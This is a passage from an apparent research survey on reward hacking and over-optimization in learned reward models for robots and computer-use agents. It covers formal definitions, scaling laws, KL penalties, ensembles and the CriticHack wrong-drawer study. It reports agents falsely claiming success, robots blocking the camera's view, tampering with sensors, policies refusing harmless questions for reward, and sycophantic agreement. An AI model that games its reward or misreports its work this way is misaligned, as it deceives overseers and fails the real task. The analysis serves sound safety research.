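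GSAR gives the judge a goal-state anchor, which is a reference for the finished task. VLMeg's reference images served a similar purpose. A reference helps the judge look for the right detail, such as which basket an object should be in. It does not help if the record leaves that detail out, and it can mislead the judge if a task has several acceptable end states.

A video of the whole run shows what the last few screenshots leave out. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ExeVRM that receives the instruction and one screenshot per step, up to 100 in total. It receives none of the agent's text, so the agent cannot earn a reward by claiming success in its log. To fit this many detailed images into memory, the program drops large uniform areas and any part of the screen that has not changed since it was last kept. It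 keeps small changes, such as an edited word.

The 8-billion-parameter version of ExeVRM judged 84.7 per cent of 789 test runs correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent for Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. Its advantage over Seed-2.0 Pro came from recognizing more of the successes, 87.7 per cent compared with 74.7. But it also accepted more failures as successes, about 18 per cent compared with about 14, as calculated from the published precision and recall.

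Many of the failures in the test were also artificial. The team made them by pairing a successful recording with an instruction that did not match it, as with some of RoboReward's training examples, and ExeVRM was trained on examples made the same way. On the part of the test with attempts by real agents, ExeVRM scored 82.5 per cent, the same as GPT-5.2 and less than Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1.

Song and colleagues argue that full video is better evidence than a few screenshots. But they compared a trained video judge with untrained Qwen models that saw few screenshots, so the gain could come from the training. Untrained models that received every screenshot at low resolution often did worse than those that received only the last one. A fair test would train two judges on the same runs, one with the full video and one with the final images. Video may help with long tasks. On the desktop benchmark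 OSWorld, Sun and colleagues found that judges with five screenshots accepted 20 per cent of failures in shorter runs, but 37 per cent in runs of more than 16 steps.

The most thorough remedy is to have the judge inspect the environment directly. For example, it can open a saved spreadsheet and read the cells instead of relying on a screenshot. For some of their training tasks on Ubuntu, Sun and colleagues had a language model write a small program along with each instruction. The program reads the relevant file or the output of a command and returns a score, so the agent's own description of what it did has no influence on the result. But some results, such as the look of a drawing, are hard to test with a program, and a program can also test the wrong thing. The check also has to run while the environment still exists, so it can't be applied to old recordings. For a robot, the equivalent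 would be to move a camera or open the drawer before deciding on the reward.

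## Reward hacking and over-optimization defined

A robot that blocks the camera's view of its target and a computer-use agent that falsely reports success both raise their scores without doing the task. Such cases are easy to recognize after they happen, but judging in advance whether a reward allows them requires a definition that also covers policies nobody has trained yet.

### When a proxy is hackable

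Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the true return that a policy π earns on average, and Ĵ(π) its average proxy return. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)  and  J(π′) < J(π).

A pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

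Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, but it becomes hackable if it also assigns 0 to the bedroom. The robot could then switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic, which would raise the proxy reward from 0 to 1 while lowering the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy can therefore safely leave things out only if they are worth no more in total than any one thing it includes.

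The definition is strict because it covers every pair of policies, including pairs that training would rarely produce. A hackable proxy therefore does not always lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

The robot above either cleans a room or doesn't, but most trained policies assign probabilities to actions. Unhackability is much harder to achieve for these policies. Skalse and colleagues consider all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, in an environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent can reach every state. They prove that two rewards are unhackable on this set of policies only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

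The simplest case has one state and two actions. A robot lowers the lid onto the pot with probability p, and otherwise holds it in front of the pot. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so J = p. If the reward model gives a to the first action and b to the second, then

Ĵ = b + (a − b) · p.

If a is larger than b, both returns rise with p and rank all policies the same way. If a equals b, the proxy is constant. If a is smaller than b, every increase in the proxy lowers the true reward.

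With only two actions, a reward model just has to rank them correctly. That is no longer enough when there are three:

| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lid properly on | 1 | 1 |
| Lid on crooked | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pot open | 0 | 0 |

This proxy ranks all three outcomes correctly, but it ranks some policies wrongly. A policy that closes the pot properly in 80 per cent of attempts and leaves it open in the rest earns 0.8 on both rewards. A policy that always leaves the lid crooked earns 0.9 on the proxy but only 0.6 on the true reward. The proxy would be unhackable only if it placed the crooked lid exactly 60 per cent of the way from the open pot to the closed one.

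The general proof also relies on straight lines. The average return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The proxy return is a similar sum over the same visit counts. Each return therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest, and if the two directions differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other.

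Skalse and colleagues show that a designer can't avoid this result by considering only policies that score close to the best possible proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The result holds for any set of policies that contains a small region in which all the action probabilities can vary freely. A neural network with fewer parameters than the environment has states can't vary them all freely, so the result does not strictly cover the set of policies it can represent. There is no general answer for such sets, and the paper gives one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that does not.

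With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. If the robot has only three policies, each of which always produces a different one of the three outcomes, a proxy that gives 1 to both closed pots and 0 to the open one is unhackable, although it does not distinguish a crooked lid from a straight one. Skalse and colleagues stated that such proxies exist for any finite list with at least two different sets of visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. In the two-action example they always lie on one line, so restricting p to a short list of values still leaves only the same three cases.

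### Noise, failed learning and tampering

A gap between proxy and true reward is not enough to show hacking, since ordinary noise also produces one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the case in which the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both have a normal distribution with mean 0, the expected true reward of an output with proxy score x̂ is

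E[X | x̂] = x̂ · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the true reward and the noise have equal variance, an output that scores 2 has an average true reward of 1, and one that scores 4 has an average true reward of 2. These scores overstate the true reward, but a higher score still means a better output on average, so this kind of noise can't make the average true reward fall as the score rises.

When a policy fails to learn, the proxy reward and the true reward both stay flat. If only the true reward is flat, the cause may be reward hacking. In the nut task of Gumbsch and colleagues, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. This was reward hacking but not over-optimization, because there was no true reward to lose.

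*Reward tampering* means the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of hacking but regard the boundary as imprecise, because if the state includes the sensor and the memory, tampering is just another behaviour that a reward could penalize. The robot that put its gripper between the camera and the object is hard to classify because it left the camera and the reward model untouched but controlled what they received. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups camera-angle tricks with tampering and rewriting tests, because all three change the medium through which an overseer observes the agent.

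### How far training can go before the true reward falls

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in language models. They would have needed a very large number of human judgments to follow the true reward through training, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
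2. The team trained proxy reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. It optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either with PPO or by *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.
4. The gold model scored the results.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d = √KL, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For best-of-n this needs no measurement, because KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, set to 0 at the start, followed two curves:

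best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. In both formulas α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
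| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak | 2.72 times the peak |

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or choosing from about 1,400 answers. Under reinforcement learning, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and falls back to its starting value by d = 12.2. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy would miss the decline.

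Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its typical error there was half that of a quadratic curve, although the study used GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score.

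Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training because it started with a higher gold score, but that score peaked at almost the same KL distance. These distances are not comparable between methods, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement.

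The gold model is also the main weakness of the experiment. It was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may have shared errors with them that this measurement could not detect. The curves also do not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### Why the curve turns

Gao and colleagues attribute a falling gold score, which noise alone can't explain, mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping.

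*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of over-optimization that doesn't depend on the reward model behaving differently on unfamiliar inputs. The possible counts of how often a policy takes each action in each state form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. As long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards increase. At a face, some action's probability has reached zero and can't fall further, so the path turns to follow the face, and the true reward may then fall.

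Suppose the reward model in the lid example gives 1 to a crooked lid, 0.9 to a straight one and 0 to an open pot. Early on, most attempts leave the pot open, and replacing them with closed pots, crooked or straight, raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once no open pots are left, the proxy can rise only if crooked lids replace straight ones. With equal numbers of each, the proxy is 0.95 and the true reward is 0.8. With only crooked lids, they are 1 and 0.6. The reward model made the same small mistake from the beginning, but it did no visible harm until there were no larger improvements left to make.

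Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grid worlds and other small artificial environments, and found that true reward fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random one. Over-optimization therefore doesn't need a neural network or a complicated task, but the figure doesn't measure how often learned reward models cause it.

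### Low error on the training data

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on labelled examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a low average error does not guarantee low *regret*, which is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible policy's. Optimization pushes the policy toward the outputs that the reward model scores highest, and these may be so rare in the data that errors on them barely affect the average.

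A small example is enough to see it. Suppose a robot can close the pot, fail, or hold the lid in front of the camera:

| Behaviour | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the pot | 20% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Fails visibly | 79.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the lid in front of the camera | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is only 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.003, but the policy with the highest learned reward always blocks the camera, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

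A small enough error would rule this out. If the average error is ε and every behaviour makes up at least a share q of the data, the model can't misjudge any behaviour by more than ε/q. The policy with the highest learned reward then has a regret of at most 2ε/q, because the model may underrate the best behaviour and overrate the chosen one. With q = 0.001, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00005. But for any fixed error above zero, the guarantee becomes worthless if the exploitable behaviour is rare enough. Robots can produce an enormous number of different videos, most of which appear in no data set.

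Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for training with a KL penalty. Such training concentrates the policy on high-scoring outputs, where small errors in the reward model can matter more than its average error suggests. They therefore train the reward model with extra weight on high-scoring examples and judge it by the true reward of the resulting policy. Their guarantees weaken when the weights come from an imperfect proxy, and their proofs cover only an idealized case in which the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the data.

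### Does a better reward model end the problem?

Some experiments with image-based rewards suggest that larger reward models may be less prone to hacking. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* trained agents only on rewards from a frozen CLIP model, and the true reward rose along with the learned one. The true reward stayed lower throughout because the reward model made mistakes, but the experimenters saw no hacking within their training budget. Larger CLIP models, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, judged recorded attempts more accurately and also produced better agents. Rocamonde and colleagues found something similar with a simulated humanoid, where behaviour that looked like hacking disappeared with larger models.

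Both results come from limited training on goals that are mostly easy to see, such as an open app or a kneeling robot. A true reward still rising when training ends may not have reached its peak. With Gao and colleagues' curve and α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3. An experiment that stopped at d = 6 would show over-optimization with β = 0.4 but not with β = 0.3.

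The most detailed evidence on the other side comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. These sizes are those of the policy, not of the reward model. The rewards were automatic rules:

- The outcome-only reward scores the form of the answer and strongly favours refusals.
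- The answer-aware reward also looks for keywords from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward adds points for mentioning things in the image, again checked by keywords.

A much larger VLM, with 235 billion parameters, judged true quality. Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking. In *decision hacking*, the model refuses harmless questions because refusals score well. In *evidence hacking*, it names objects to raise its score without basing its answer on the image. In *reward-form hacking*, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the question. One answer can combine several of these.

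The main measure is the reward hacking rate, the percentage of the trained model's answers that the judge classified as hacking. These are the rates on data without ambiguous cases:

| Policy size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

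Larger policies and policies trained with the answer-aware reward hacked less often, but no combination of policy size and reward brought the hacking rate to zero. On ambiguous questions, the smallest policy's hacking rate with the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1 per cent.

Two further measures compare each answer with the same model's answer before reinforcement learning. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in quality on a scale from 0 to 10, and the worse rate is the share of answers whose quality fell. With the outcome-only reward, the largest model's average fell by 0.64 and 54.9 per cent of its answers got worse. With the answer-aware reward, its average rose by 0.22 even though 26.4 per cent of its answers got worse.

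The fourth measure, the newly rewarded failure rate, is the hacking rate among only those answers that earned more proxy reward than before. In several settings it exceeded the overall hacking rate, so Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures. The measure alone doesn't prove this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer to the same question was already a hack. Average quality also fell with the outcome-only reward, which is stronger evidence.

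Adding visual evidence made the results slightly worse at every size. But on questions about charts, where a VLM rather than a keyword search checked the evidence, the hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reliability of the check. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different tasks, and the changes were small.

Hacking rates also depended on the learning algorithm. In a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. GRPO had hacking rates of 48 to 53 per cent, while RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, had rates of 67 to 68 per cent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a single +5 among eight answers gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 6 under RLOO. This division limits the effect of a rare large reward, although it magnifies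 that of a rare small one. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 per cent for the smallest policy to 45.5 per cent for the one with 8 billion parameters.

These results refute the idea that a larger policy makes a poor reward safe. They are weaker evidence about better reward models, because the rewards were crude rules and the outcome-only one strongly encouraged refusals. The judge also came from the same model family as the policies and may miss the same errors. Neither side has tested a strong, frozen VLM reward over a very long training run. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments with text, where larger reward models delayed the peak but did not remove it. A developer with a fixed training budget may only need a long enough delay.

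### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

A KL penalty discourages exploits that are rare under the starting policy. In the camera-blocking example, suppose the starting policy behaves as in the data and β, now the strength of the penalty, is 0.04. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each behaviour's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This policy blocks the camera about once for every 156 times it closes the pot, so the penalty almost solves the problem. But if the reward model scored blocking the camera 1.3 instead of 1, blocked views would outnumber closed pots by about 12 to 1.

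How well the penalty protects against over-optimization therefore depends on how large the errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, where very large errors are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are more common. With light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty allows the best policy's true reward to become arbitrarily high. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the starting policy. The language reward models they examined looked light-tailed. A reward limited to 0 or 1 can't grow without limit, but a policy can still earn a 1 every time for the wrong behaviour.

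Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Stopping before the fall

Stopping at the peak would avoid over-optimization, but the proxy curve doesn't show where the peak is. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the directions of the true and the proxy reward differ by at most an angle θ. Training should stop when

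(gain in proxy return) / (change in visit counts) < sin θ · ‖R̂‖,

where ‖R̂‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. For θ = 30 degrees, that means stopping once the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate. Up to that point, no true reward within the angle can have fallen.

The rule prevented a fall in all of their experiments. It also gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows. If the designer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also needs the policy's visit counts, which are hard to estimate for a robot that sees through a camera. A simpler option is to have people rate a sample of rollouts at intervals and keep the policy with the highest ratings. This doesn't require an estimate of the angle, but the sample has to be large enough to reveal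 a decline.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

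When a single reward model chose the best of several candidate summaries of a Reddit post, its choice beat the starting policy's summary in 85.3 per cent of cases. Using an ensemble of five reward models raised this to 87.3 per cent when the models shared their pretraining and 90 per cent when they were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored these comparisons. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on those data showed more hacking after reinforcement learning, so the percentages may be somewhat too high.

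When all the members made the same mistake, the ensemble gave no protection. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When they rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. The members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, but they can agree confidently on outputs far from anything in their training data, and optimization moves the policy towards those outputs.

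*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same outcome in an experiment on school mathematics problems. Several language models judged the answers together, which made the reward smoother than with one judge, but late in training the policy's accuracy still fell while the combined reward kept rising.

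## When success and a hidden failure rise together

Over-optimization eventually lowers the true reward, so measuring the true reward reveals the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that gives no such warning. They trained a robot policy on a learned reward and its success rate rose, but the robot also became more likely to act on the wrong object.

### The wrong drawer

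The robot's task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet in a simulator. It started with a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by removing random noise in several steps, which had learned only by imitating demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained this policy further with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. At the end of each rollout, a frozen Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and this estimate was the reward. In comparison runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

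A rollout counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the robot made little progress. In 512 test rollouts, the starting policy had 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

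| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, progress at every step | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Each of the five runs in the first row raised wrong-drawer failures by at least 9.2 points, while no run trained on the simulator's measurement raised them by more than 4.1. Three more runs with each of these two rewards, on a second machine, gave similar results. The problem doesn't come from using only the final success probability, because it also appears in the last row, which uses the reward that Robometer's developers published for training robots. That reward adds up progress scores until the success probability passes 0.6. The problem isn't specific to Robometer either. *RoboReward* had warned that over-rewarding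 failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour, and this happened here with its own model.

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. They tested the starting policy, three Robometer runs and three runs trained on the simulator's measurement, with 120 trials for each group. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials with the starting policy, 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's measurement. The gap between the two kinds of training has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. Success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent with Robometer, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

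### Why two common checks pass

A developer may check before training whether the reward model separates successes from failures, and during training whether the success rate rises. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But it was 0.914 against other failures and only 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is the average of these two, weighted by how common each failure is:

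(352/424) · 0.914 + (72/424) · 0.539 = 0.850.

Failures other than wrong-drawer ones make up 83 per cent of the total, so they largely determine the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success.

Something close to that happened with a second starting policy, which had already been trained on both RoboReward and Robometer in earlier experiments. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 rollouts from this policy and from versions of it at later stages of training. Robometer's overall AUROC on these rollouts was 0.813, but wrong-drawer failures usually scored higher than successes and received 13 of the 16 highest scores.

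The success rate did not reveal the increase in wrong-drawer failures because they mostly replaced other failures rather than successes. Luo and colleagues tested the second starting policy on the same 512 starting conditions before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

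Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded rollouts with different instructions to test whether Robometer's score depended on which drawer the instruction named. When the instruction named the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle one still scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.60 for failures that had opened the top one. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", both averages fell below 0.02. The score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B showed the same weakness.

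This is surprising, because Robometer's training included videos paired with the instruction for a different task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also reported that a robot trained with it learned to avoid moving the wrong object. A likely explanation is that most of the mismatched pairs differed in more than which of several similar objects the robot handled, so the model could reject them without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

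Other evidence suggests that wrong-object failures aren't hard for every judge to detect. *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark of 2,197 robot attempts, reports that detectors reliably catch failures that can be seen from which object moved, but do little better than guessing when success depends on whether two parts made contact. Detectors trained for robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Missing the wrong drawer may therefore be a weakness of specialized reward models, or a problem in scenes with several similar objects, while almost any judge could miss a loose connection.

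### How training reweights outcomes

The KL-penalized objective explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures can increase together. Suppose the policy could give any probability to each rollout τ. Its starting probabilities are π₀(τ), its reward is r(τ), and β is the strength of the penalty. Define a new policy

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(τ) = β · log(Z · π\*(τ) / π₀(τ)). Substituting that into the objective gives

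E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The term β · log Z is the same for every policy. The divergence from π\* is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy under the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived this result for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it for agents.

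Ideal training with a KL penalty thus multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For an outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, the new share is

p(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M,

where p₀(c) is the starting share, M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over rollouts with that outcome, and M is the average over all rollouts. Weak optimization means a large β, so exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then becomes

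p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β),

where r̄_c is the outcome's mean score and r̄ is the mean over all rollouts. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds the same condition in language models that agree with a user's false belief. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the test questions, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

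In the drawer task, the mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. The next table applies the reweighting with 1/β = 2, a value chosen only for illustration. For simplicity, it gives every rollout with the same outcome the same score.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Multiplier exp(2 × score) | New share |
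|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer. With still stronger optimization, the wrong-drawer share in this example would keep growing until it reached about 37 per cent, at 1/β ≈ 9. By then, other failures would make up only 4 per cent of rollouts, and successes would start to displace wrong-drawer failures because successes score 0.03 higher. With the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures scored higher than successes (0.70 versus 0.63), so successes would not displace them.

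Luo and colleagues did the calculation with each rollout's own score, and chose β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The calculation predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. The actual increases, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction for wrong-drawer failures was too low, perhaps because reweighting can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while real training also produces new ones.

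### When success falls

Under strong optimization, an outcome's highest scores matter more than its average. Suppose half of the wrong-drawer failures in the table score 0.80 and the other half 0.42, which leaves their average at 0.61. The shares then change as follows:

| 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 29% | 24% | 47% |
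| 20 | 9% | 91% | under 1% |

At first success rises, as before. Later the best-scoring wrong-drawer failures displace almost everything else, including most of the successes.

Luo and colleagues saw successes fall when they restricted the policy to choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which led to fairly consistent behaviour. In one run, GRPO raised the average Robometer score from 0.30 to 0.79, but successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 test rollouts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on the simulator's measurement instead of the Robometer score led to 54 successes. The fall in successes is ordinary over-optimization, and a developer who counted successes would notice it.

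The restricted policies also allowed a broader test of the rule, across drawer and stacking tasks, two learning algorithms and two reward models. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, so training on a learned reward does not always increase them. The reweighting formula applied to 26 of these settings, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the changes in success. However, the formula used the reward gain that each run had already achieved, so these were not true forecasts.

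### Three predictions about stacking

Luo and colleagues made real forecasts for a stacking task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy was trained on demonstrations that stacked the two cubes equally often. It chose between them mostly by position, so when the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the other one.

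Training on this task therefore mainly changes which position the policy chooses, and a wrong stack replaces a correct one. Wrong stacks should then become more common if they score higher than correct stacks, not just higher than the average rollout. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the correct cube, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the lower of the two positions, whichever cube the robot used.

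The researchers fixed a prediction for each arrangement before training three policies on it:

| Position of the target | Decoy | Predicted wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Nearly the same red | More | 20% → 69% |
| Lower | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Upper | Nearly the same red in some rollouts, blue in others | No increase | 18% → 0% |

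In the third arrangement, stacking a blue decoy earned a low score. The policy made one choice of position for both decoys, so on average it gained more by choosing the target's position. The success rate rose to 88 per cent in the second arrangement and 84 per cent in the third. In the first arrangement, the policy could also have learned the task, because training on the true outcome removed every wrong stack.

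These results are the best evidence for the rule, because it correctly predicted when wrong stacks would increase and when they would not. But the predictions required knowing how the policy chose a cube. In the second arrangement, wrong stacks scored about 0.52 before training, while the average rollout scored 0.34. The comparison used for the drawer task would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared.

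### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with. On the drawer task these are all rollouts, and on the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

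The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in the studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can label videos of a real robot. The check was correct in all nine studies in which training could change the whole action-generating network. Seven of these predictions were made before training, and two, including the one for the main drawer experiment, were made afterwards.

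The check also fits the real-robot results. In 120 trials of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials.

If the check flags a reward model, training more gently is not enough. With the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40, so stopping early would have limited the increase but not prevented it. Luo and colleagues also tried comparing instructions by subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but the resulting score ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes even more often.

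A reward with better information did help. The researchers trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer rollouts with outcome labels from the simulator. Policies trained on its output, again from the second starting policy, gained 15.8 points in success without an increase in wrong-drawer failures. But the classifier works for only one task and needs outcome labels, and much of the appeal of a general reward model is that it doesn't need them.

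### Putting the other objects back

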